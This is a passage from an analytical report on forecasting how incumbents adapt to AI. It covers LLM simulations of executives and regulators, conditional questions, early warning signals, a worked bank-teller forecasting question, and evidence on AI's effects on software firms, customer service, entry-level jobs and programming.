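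The best-documented business case is an anecdote. In 1999 the New Zealand government split up its remaining state electricity generator, and a private competitor, Contact Energy, wanted to know how the new companies would behave. Contact's executives played the managers of those companies in trading simulations, but ignored the results because the players behaved so differently from how the executives thought sensible competitors would. A Contact manager later told Green that the exercise had "foretold the future" and that ignoring it had been costly. Managers have less reason to report simulations that misled them.

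A war game may be more useful for finding possible responses than for estimating how likely they are. Managers who play a rival for a day may think of a move that nobody had listed, which would fix one of the weaknesses of Green's method.

### Simulating incumbents with language models

Language models make it practical to run a role-play hundreds of times. Researchers have begun to test whether a model can stand in for a particular executive, official or negotiator, with mixed results.

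In the largest test, *CFOs Meet LLMs*, Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026) told OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to play the chief financial officer of a named company on a given date and rate its optimism about the American economy from 0 to 100. They compared 6,075 of these ratings with the real officers' answers to the same survey between 2002 and 2025. The model's ratings explained 27 percent of the variation in the real ones. That share was only 10 percent when the model had none of the officer's earlier answers, and 49 percent when it had more than three. Company facts and web searches added little by comparison. The model explained only about 7 percent of the variation in the officers' expectations for their companies' revenue growth.

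So the accuracy of a simulated executive depends mostly on how good the record of the real one is. Graham and colleagues tested what finance chiefs say in a survey, which is not the same as whether they will close a branch. Garzon-Vico, Komalapati and colleagues (2026), in *Using Large Language Models to Construct Virtual Top Managers*, built virtual chief executives from speeches and annual reports, but tested them on moral dilemmas, not business decisions.

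Simulated regulators have the highest scores. In *FedSight AI*, Hou, Rao and colleagues (2025) had copies of GPT-4o, now an old model, play members of the committee that sets American interest rates. The simulated committee debated and voted, and its decision matched the real one at 15 of 16 meetings in 2023 and 2024. But one of the agents read the odds implied by futures prices, which often reveal the outcome two days before a meeting, and *FedSight AI* does not report how well those odds would have done alone. Always predicting "no change" would have been right at nine of the 16 meetings. The system also got every meeting in 2018 right, but OpenAI trained GPT-4o years later, so the model may have recalled those decisions from its training data. A simulation of a regulator deciding on an AI product would have no futures prices to use.

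Legislators are also easier to predict because they vote on known party lines. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) reports that Kreutner and colleagues simulated votes in the European Parliament and scored 0.793 on a measure where 1 is perfect.

Language models do worse when the parties respond to one another. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the same briefings and choices as teams of students playing governments, companies and agencies in four crises. The models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time in the first round, but only 16 to 33 percent in the second, after everyone had seen the results. Each choice had three to six options, so random picking would have matched about 17 to 33 percent of the time. The comparison was also with students, not real decision-makers. *Can LLMs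 Be CEOs?* (2026) cites business benchmarks in which leading models wrote coherent strategies but struggled to respond to competitors.

The models in the crisis games mostly justified their choices by appealing to cooperation and stability, and rarely reasoned like adversaries. A forecaster who relied on them would probably underestimate how much an incumbent will defend itself politically. Yet *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared older models with 214 national security experts in a wargame and found that the models could be more aggressive. The bias seems to depend on the model and the scenario, so a fixed adjustment can't correct for it.

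Simulations also tend to agree with one another too much. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) reran nine published experiments on business decisions with models in place of people. The models often reproduced the main effect but not the spread of responses. For finance chiefs with no earlier answers on file, the model's ratings varied only about a quarter as much as the chiefs' own. If 95 of 100 simulated boards choose to cut staff, the chance that the real board will do so may be far below 95 percent.

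A simulation's realism is a poor substitute for testing its predictions against outcomes. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes an Arctic wargame in which AI played Russia, partly to see whether experts would recognise its behaviour as realistic. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* objects that such games produce data about language models, not people.

### Reference classes and conditional questions

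Structured analogies use a few close cases, while a reference class includes every case of the same kind. Some reference classes for incumbents' decisions exist, such as the sample of drug company purchases in *Killer Acquisitions*. For most decisions, such as whether a union will trade away a ban on machines, nobody has compiled the cases, so the forecaster has to use analogies.

A conditional question asks for the probability of one event if another happens. For example, if the FDA clears software that reports normal mammograms without a radiologist by the end of 2028, will American residency programmes offer fewer radiology places in 2032 than in 2028? Metaculus, a public forecasting site, publishes such questions in pairs, one in case the condition is met and one in case it isn't. It doesn't score the question whose condition fails.

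Suppose a forecaster thinks FDA clearance has a 40 percent chance, and that the number of places has a 45 percent chance of falling with clearance and a 20 percent chance without it. The overall probability of a fall is 0.4 × 45 + 0.6 × 20, or 30 percent. If the probability were the same with or without clearance, the FDA's decision wouldn't affect the forecast, and the forecaster could study something else.

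FDA clearance may have no effect on the chance that places fall, even though the forecast is 45 percent with clearance and 20 percent without it. Suppose the software is equally likely to be good or poor, and that good software has a 70 percent chance of clearance and poor software 10 percent. Suppose also that places fall with a probability of 50 percent if the software is good and 10 percent if it is poor, whether or not the FDA clears it, because hospitals can also use good software to help their doctors. These assumptions produce the same 45 and 20 percent. Clearance is then only a sign that the software works, so it would be a mistake to use the forecast to argue for or against approval.

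Expert bodies also make conditional forecasts, as UBS did for shop closures and BLS does in its projections, though readers often ignore the condition. The condition needs to be defined as precisely as the outcome. Otherwise it is hard to tell whether the condition has been met, as with UBS's online share.

### Signals that arrive early

Incumbents usually reveal a response before it shows up in employment figures.

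| Signal | What it can reveal | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Investment plans | Whether money is going into new sites or into replacing staff | Firms can cancel or delay what they announce |
| Acquisitions | That the incumbent wants the technology, or wants it gone | Both look alike until the product appears or vanishes |
| Lobbying disclosures | Which bills worry a firm | American filings don't split spending by issue |
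| Contract clauses | The date a restriction ends | The two sides may renew it |
| Training places | How many staff employers expect to need years ahead | Funding can limit places too |
| Prices | Whether customers are getting the savings | Firms can hide a price change in a bundle |

Contract clauses give the longest warning, almost four years in the dockworkers' case. Training places give the next longest in slow professions like radiology. Prices move later but help distinguish an incumbent that will expand from one that will keep the savings and cut staff. Surveys of finance chiefs are also useful. Graham and colleagues note that the answers, even when biased, are linked to companies' later decisions.

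A signal should change a forecast less if it often appears without the predicted response. Suppose a forecaster gives a hospital group a 25 percent chance of cutting its radiologists within five years, and the group then freezes its training places. If 60 percent of groups that cut radiologists freeze training places first, and 15 percent of groups that don't cut them also freeze places, the chance rises to 57 percent. If freezes are equally common in both kinds of group, the forecast should not change. The estimate will also be wrong if the forecaster counts the same evidence twice, for example by treating a hiring freeze and a fall in job advertisements as separate signals when both come from one bad budget.

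### A question that leaves no room for excuses

The occupation of bank teller has better records than most, so it suits a model question:

> Will the Bureau of Labor Statistics report 254,400 or fewer U.S. teller jobs for 2030 in its first employment projections with 2030 as the base year?

The forecast concerns the number of jobs in an occupation, including part-time jobs. The threshold is 25 percent below the 2025 count of 339,200. BLS published that count in August 2026, so its 2030 figure should appear in the second half of 2031. If BLS hasn't published it by the end of that year, the outcome will depend on whether its separate wage survey shows a 25 percent fall from May 2025 to May 2030.

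Each detail of the question rules out an excuse for a wrong forecast. A forecaster who expected a collapse can't say that it is merely late, because a fall to 250,000 in 2032 counts as a miss. A sceptic can't blame a recession or a merger, because the question counts lost jobs whatever the cause. Nobody can blame the banks' adaptation, because the probability was supposed to allow for it. Banks may also give tellers a new title, or the government may revise its list of occupations. If BLS redefines tellers, the question uses BLS's own conversion between the old and new definitions, and is void if BLS publishes none.

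A companion question on the number of bank offices, which the FDIC counts every June, can show how banks responded. If teller jobs fall below the threshold while the number of offices holds steady, banks will have reorganised their branches. If both fall steeply, banks will have closed many branches instead.

About 20 percent is a reasonable first estimate. Teller jobs would have to shrink by 5.6 percent a year to reach the threshold. They shrank by roughly 4.6 percent a year between 2018 and 2025, a period that includes the pandemic, and BLS expects them to shrink by only 1.4 percent a year from now on.

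## Do forecasts of AI disruption made in 2025 and 2026 allow for adaptation?

Unlike the question about tellers, few forecasts about AI include a threshold and a date. Four prominent ones differ in the assumptions behind them about what incumbents will do. In the table, AI agents are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, Gartner is a market research firm, and Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive.

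| Forecast | Unit | Deadline | Assumption about incumbents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents will make established business software obsolete (investors, early 2026) | Firms | None | They lose customers faster than they can sell AI themselves |
| AI agents will resolve 80 percent of common customer service issues alone (Gartner, March 2025) | Tasks | 2029 | They adopt the agents |
| AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs (Amodei, May 2025) | Jobs at one career stage | One to five years | They hire fewer beginners and don't find them new work |
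| Office and administrative jobs will fall 4 percent (BLS, August 2026) | Group of occupations | 2035 | They adapt about as fast as in the past |

### Established software firms

Most business software is now sold as software as a service (SaaS), a subscription that customers use over the web. Customers usually pay for each employee with access, or "seat". In early February 2026 a new legal tool from Anthropic set off a fall in software shares, according to Reuters' *US software stocks hit by Anthropic wake-up call on AI disruption* (2026). Axios' *The AI disruption in software is here* (2026) reports that the selling began with legal and data companies such as Thomson Reuters and LegalZoom, then spread. Within days an index of large American software companies was on course to lose more than $950 billion, according to Singh's *U.S. software shares extend declines on mounting fears over AI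 disruption*.

Forrester's *SaaS As We Know It Is Dead* lists investors' fears that customers might get their agents from someone else, that agents might make paid seats obsolete, and that start-ups might use AI to copy complicated products. A software firm could respond by selling its own agents, changing how it charges or buying the start-ups. Reading the fears as a forecast of ruin leaves out those responses.

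A fall in share prices is hard to judge as a forecast. Investors may value a firm 20 percent lower because they see a one-in-five chance that it will become worthless, or because they are sure it will earn a fifth less than they had thought. A broad index of North American software shares fell by just over 20 percent in the year to February 6, according to Struta (2026), so even after that fall investors weren't treating the firms as certain to fail.

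Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relationships, has adapted largely by buying other companies. In 2026 it bought Fin, a customer service start-up, for $3.6 billion. It also agreed to buy Braze, a marketing software firm, for about $5.6 billion and Cresta, which automates customer service, for $2.7 billion, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*. The three deals total about $11.9 billion, roughly eight times Salesforce's free cash flow in its latest quarter. Salesforce has also connected its software to ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot, so that staff can update sales records from a chatbot. Salesforce keeps the data, but staff who do this are using the AI company's product instead of Salesforce's own interface.

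Whether that bargain works depends on how much the data is worth. Henriques (2026), writing with Jeffrey Sonnenfeld and Steven Tian, argues in *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't* that an agent trying to close a sale still needs the customer's history, which sits in Salesforce. They point out that annual recurring revenue from Salesforce's own agent product grew fifteenfold in its first 18 months, to $1.5 billion. That is only about 3 percent of Salesforce's current annual revenue.

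Results so far show slower growth, not displacement. Salesforce's revenue rose 13 percent in the quarter to October, to $11.63 billion, but the company forecast growth of only 8 to 10 percent for the next quarter, and its shares fell more than 10 percent after hours. Without its purchase of another firm, Informatica, revenue grew about 9 percent, according to the Yicai reporter 刘 (2026) in *AI软件股冰火两重天，华尔街担忧SaaS被颠覆*. ServiceNow, whose software runs companies' internal workflows, beat revenue estimates in October and raised its target for AI sales, but its shares fell 19 percent because contract growth had slowed (Moadel, 2026, *ServiceNow Tumbles 19% as Slower Contract Growth Overshadows Raised AI Target*). By November 22 they were down nearly 43 percent since January, according to AktienCheck's *Salesforce Aktie* (2026).

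How a firm charges seems to matter more than how early it took up AI. Snowflake, which stores and processes companies' data, charges by use, so it earns more when agents query more data. Its product revenue rose 45 percent in the year to October. But AI work has lower margins, which reduced Snowflake's gross margin on products from 76 to 72.6 percent. C3.ai had been selling AI to businesses for years before agents arrived, yet its quarterly revenue fell 29 percent and it withdrew its forecast for the year. Firms that charge per seat have the replacement problem that Arrow described, since an agent that does several employees' work may lose them several seats.

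Gartner estimated in July that agents put up to $234 billion of business software spending at risk by 2030, about a fifth of the total. Its analyst George Brocklehurst expects the industry to change rather than disappear. Chris Selland, who had written about the "SaaSpocalypse" in the spring, now thinks it was premature. In *The SaaSpocalypse May Be Overstated, But It’s Not Wrong* (2026), he expects AI companies to win personal productivity software first, because one person can decide to switch, and then to take work from the big systems one workflow at a time.

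Selland gives no date, so no result could yet prove him wrong. A testable version of his forecast might be that Salesforce's subscription revenue, excluding firms it buys after 2026, will be lower in 2030 than in 2026. The exclusion matters because an incumbent can increase its revenue by buying other firms while its original business shrinks.

### Customer service

Gartner's forecast is about tasks, so an agent could resolve 80 percent of common issues and still leave many staff dealing with the uncommon ones. In the same month, Gartner forecast that half of the organisations planning to cut their customer service staff significantly would abandon those plans by 2027, so it allowed for employers changing course.

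The payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the focus on cost had lowered quality, and Klarna started recruiting people again. Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 call-centre jobs in mid-2025 after introducing an AI voice bot, then reversed the decision and apologised.

These reversals were small. Klarna kept its AI assistant, and said later in 2025 that it was doing the work of more than 800 human agents. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, said the same year that the company had cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because AI agents had taken over much of the work. Salesforce moved some of those staff to other jobs, and has since spent billions of dollars on Fin and Cresta. Reversals are probably overrepresented in the news, because a company that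 apologises for a cut makes a better story than one that quietly stops hiring.

The national figures for customer service jobs have fallen faster than the official projection. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projected that the number of customer service representatives would fall from 2,814,000 in 2024 to 2,660,300 in 2034. Its next set of figures, *Occupations with the largest job declines*, gives 2,666,000 for 2025. If the two counts are comparable, 96 percent of the projected ten-year decline happened in the first year. They may not be fully comparable, because BLS can revise its data between rounds. But its wage survey also shows a drop of 130,180 jobs, or 4.8 percent, in the year to May 2025, the Daily Herald reports.

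BLS now projects that employment in the occupation will fall another 5.3 percent by 2035. If it instead kept falling by 4.8 percent a year, the occupation would lose 39 percent of its jobs in ten years. One year of data is too little to establish a trend, and companies also cut these jobs by moving call centres abroad. Still, this is the occupation where incumbents' adoption of AI is most plausibly reducing employment.

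Losses elsewhere are smaller. The 18 occupations that BLS had named as exposed to AI have about 10 million jobs in total. Their combined employment fell by 0.2 percent in the same year, while total employment rose by 0.8 percent, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026).

### Entry-level office work

Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent. Nothing like that had happened when the one-year deadline passed in May 2026, and the five-year deadline is in 2030.

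The best evidence for a milder forecast is the 19 percent shortfall in young workers' employment that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found. The first version of their paper, in August 2025, put the gap at 13 percent, though the two figures may not measure quite the same thing. The end of the post-pandemic hiring boom in technology and rising interest rates also hurt beginners in these years. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) found almost no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours in exposed occupations, but their records ended in 2024, before agents were common.

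Attrition usually softens the effect of automation on workers, but it can speed up job losses among beginners. If people hold a junior post for three years on average, about a third leave each year. An employer that stopped hiring juniors would have about 44 percent of its junior staff left after two years without dismissing anyone. Perhaps 4 percent of dockworkers leave each year, so the same decline would take about twenty years among them.

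Employers may also have reason to favour experienced staff. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes an analysis of more than 30 million code contributions, in which less experienced programmers used AI most but the productivity gains went to experienced ones. The data run to the end of 2024, so they mostly cover earlier tools.

Amodei's forecast leaves out the possibility that firms will redesign junior jobs, for example by having beginners check agents' work. Firms have a reason to do this, since one that trains nobody must eventually hire experienced people from elsewhere. But each firm can hope that its rivals will pay for the training. If most firms rely on their rivals to do it, the adaptation won't happen, even though every employer would benefit.

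### The official method

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) comes closest to allowing for adaptation, because it projects past trends forward and those trends include whatever incumbents did to adapt. It says that job losses from new technology have typically taken longer than technologists expect. BLS expects AI to make radiologists more efficient, for example, but still projects that their number will grow 2.7 percent by 2034 because it expects patients to need more care.

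BLS assumes full employment in the final year of its projections, so they can show AI moving jobs between occupations but not causing mass unemployment. In the same article, BLS says that its methods "are not designed to account for rapid change". If employers adapt to AI in the usual way but three times as fast, the projections will get the direction of change right but its size wrong.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics revises its projections each year. For 2023–33, it projected employment growth of 17.9 percent for software developers and 11.8 percent for software testers. For 2025–35, it projects 10 percent for the two combined, which is lower than either earlier figure. Its outlook for these jobs has therefore become noticeably worse in two years.

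In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) also began to sort occupations into four levels of AI exposure. According to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, BLS ranked every occupation on five outside measures, three of what AI could do and two of how people use it, and grouped the results. BLS warns that a category is not a forecast of job losses, that the measures ignore bottlenecks, and that the three measures of what AI could do assume AI from mid-2023 or earlier. Because the ranks only compare occupations with one another, the categories would stay the same if AI became twice as good at every job.

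### More code, few extra releases

Employers have adopted AI most in programming, so the field offers an early look at the effects of absorption. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools.

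Developers who had adopted every generation of tools, up to agents that work unsupervised, made 180 percent more commits (saved batches of changes) and worked on 50 percent more projects. They published only 30 percent more releases (finished versions that people can install). Labour per unit of output would have fallen to 0.36 of its old level if measured by commits, but to 0.77 if measured by releases. A forecaster who assumed constant output would predict a loss of 64 percent of jobs using commits and 23 percent using releases.

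Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by bottlenecks. People still have to review code and decide what to release, and extra code can't replace that work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. This measures how easily one input can replace another, and zero would mean not at all. For a single stage with equal weights, which is a simplification of their model, output is

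Y = [½·C^(−3) + ½·H^(−3)]^(−1/3)

Here C is the amount of code and H is people's capacity to review and release it, both starting at 1. The exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25.

| Code (C) | Human capacity (H) | Output (Y) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2.8 | 1 | 1.24 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.26 |
| 2.8 | 2 | 2.27 |

Once code has nearly tripled, even unlimited code adds almost nothing. But if AI also doubles the speed of review, output nearly doubles.

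Customer demand may be another bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in the Apple and Google stores and more new Chrome extensions since mid-2025, but no rise in total use of new apps in their first three months. Many of the additional apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. Cheaper production doesn't yet seem to bring many more buyers to consumer apps. The study doesn't cover software that companies buy or build for themselves, where demand could be very different.

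### Why the old pattern might hold

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the fullest argument for slow change. They distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful products, and people and organisations changing how they work, and argue that the last sets the pace. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners had redesigned the buildings and the flow of work, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow a similar course, with more and more jobs consisting of specifying and supervising what AI does.

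The programming data fit this account, since AI sped up writing code long before it sped up the work around it. So does the experience of Klarna, which learned what its staff contributed only after replacing some of them. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest where mistakes are serious and someone is held responsible for them, as in medicine. It is weaker where customers can simply start using a new tool, as bank customers did with smartphones.

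### Why it might break

Tellers and radiologists kept their jobs because machines left them enough to do, but AI may take over the remaining tasks too. In November 2026 METR, which tests AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models could complete, about half the time, tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The tasks are mostly in software and have checkable answers, so they leave out much of office work. But reviewing code is also a software task, and the last row of the table describes what happens if AI gets good at it.

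New firms are also larger than usual. Salesforce could buy Fin, but it can't buy Anthropic, which was earning around $65 billion a year by September 2026 (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Salesforce's latest quarter implies about $47 billion a year. Some of Anthropic's revenue comes from incumbents that build its models into their products, so Anthropic both supplies and competes with them. New firms can also organise work around agents from the start, without having to redesign jobs made for people. Bigger firms adopt AI faster, which favours incumbents, but only if they also reorganise their work.

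Work can also leave an occupation by moving to the customer. In *AI automation anxiety*, Frey argues that the bank teller story is falsely reassuring, because AI will create a self-service economy in which people do for themselves what they used to pay for. This differs from the argument behind his 47 percent estimate. A client who uses a chatbot to draft a simple contract never contacts a law firm, so the firm can lose the work even if it adopts every available tool. Travel agents lost bookings in the same way. Forecasters who study only how employers use AI would miss this shift, as would those who rely on exposure scores.

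### Low on capability, high on displacement

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd graded 18 months of AI forecasts and found that most had been too low. In August 2025 he had expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most forecasters expected a lower score, but AI reached 94 percent by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a famous open problem in mathematics. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems.

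Forecasters did better over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared survey answers with results at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. Forecasts for computer use and fixing software were also fairly close, and only the cybersecurity forecast was far too low.

Forecasts about jobs have tended to miss in the other direction, by predicting too much change. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), a website that tracks predictions, had graded five by August. The only one to come true was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The four misses included Hinton's forecast about radiologists and Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site picks the most prominent predictions, so its 20 percent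 success rate is weak evidence about forecasts in general. Todd correctly expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now.

Forecasts that underestimate AI's capabilities and forecasts that overestimate job losses go wrong for different reasons. Todd blames the low capability forecasts partly on people treating progress as a straight line, when a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a test can be as big a step as one from 10 to 20. Displacement forecasters more often leave out the steps between AI being able to do a task and jobs being lost. At the end of 2025 people were using AI for 5.7 percent of work tasks, according to Todd, more than the 4 percent that most forecasters had expected. If AI halved the time for each of those tasks, and all tasks took equally long, it would save less than 3 percent of working time. Forecasters could therefore underestimate both AI's capabilities and its use,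 and still expect far too many job losses.

The errors can also offset each other. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to be able to do an occupation's work in 2032 and the jobs to disappear at once. If AI can do the work in 2028 and employers take six years to reorganise, the jobs disappear in 2034, two years later than forecast. If the change takes just two years, because AI agents do the reorganising too or because new firms take the market, the jobs disappear in 2030, two years earlier than forecast.
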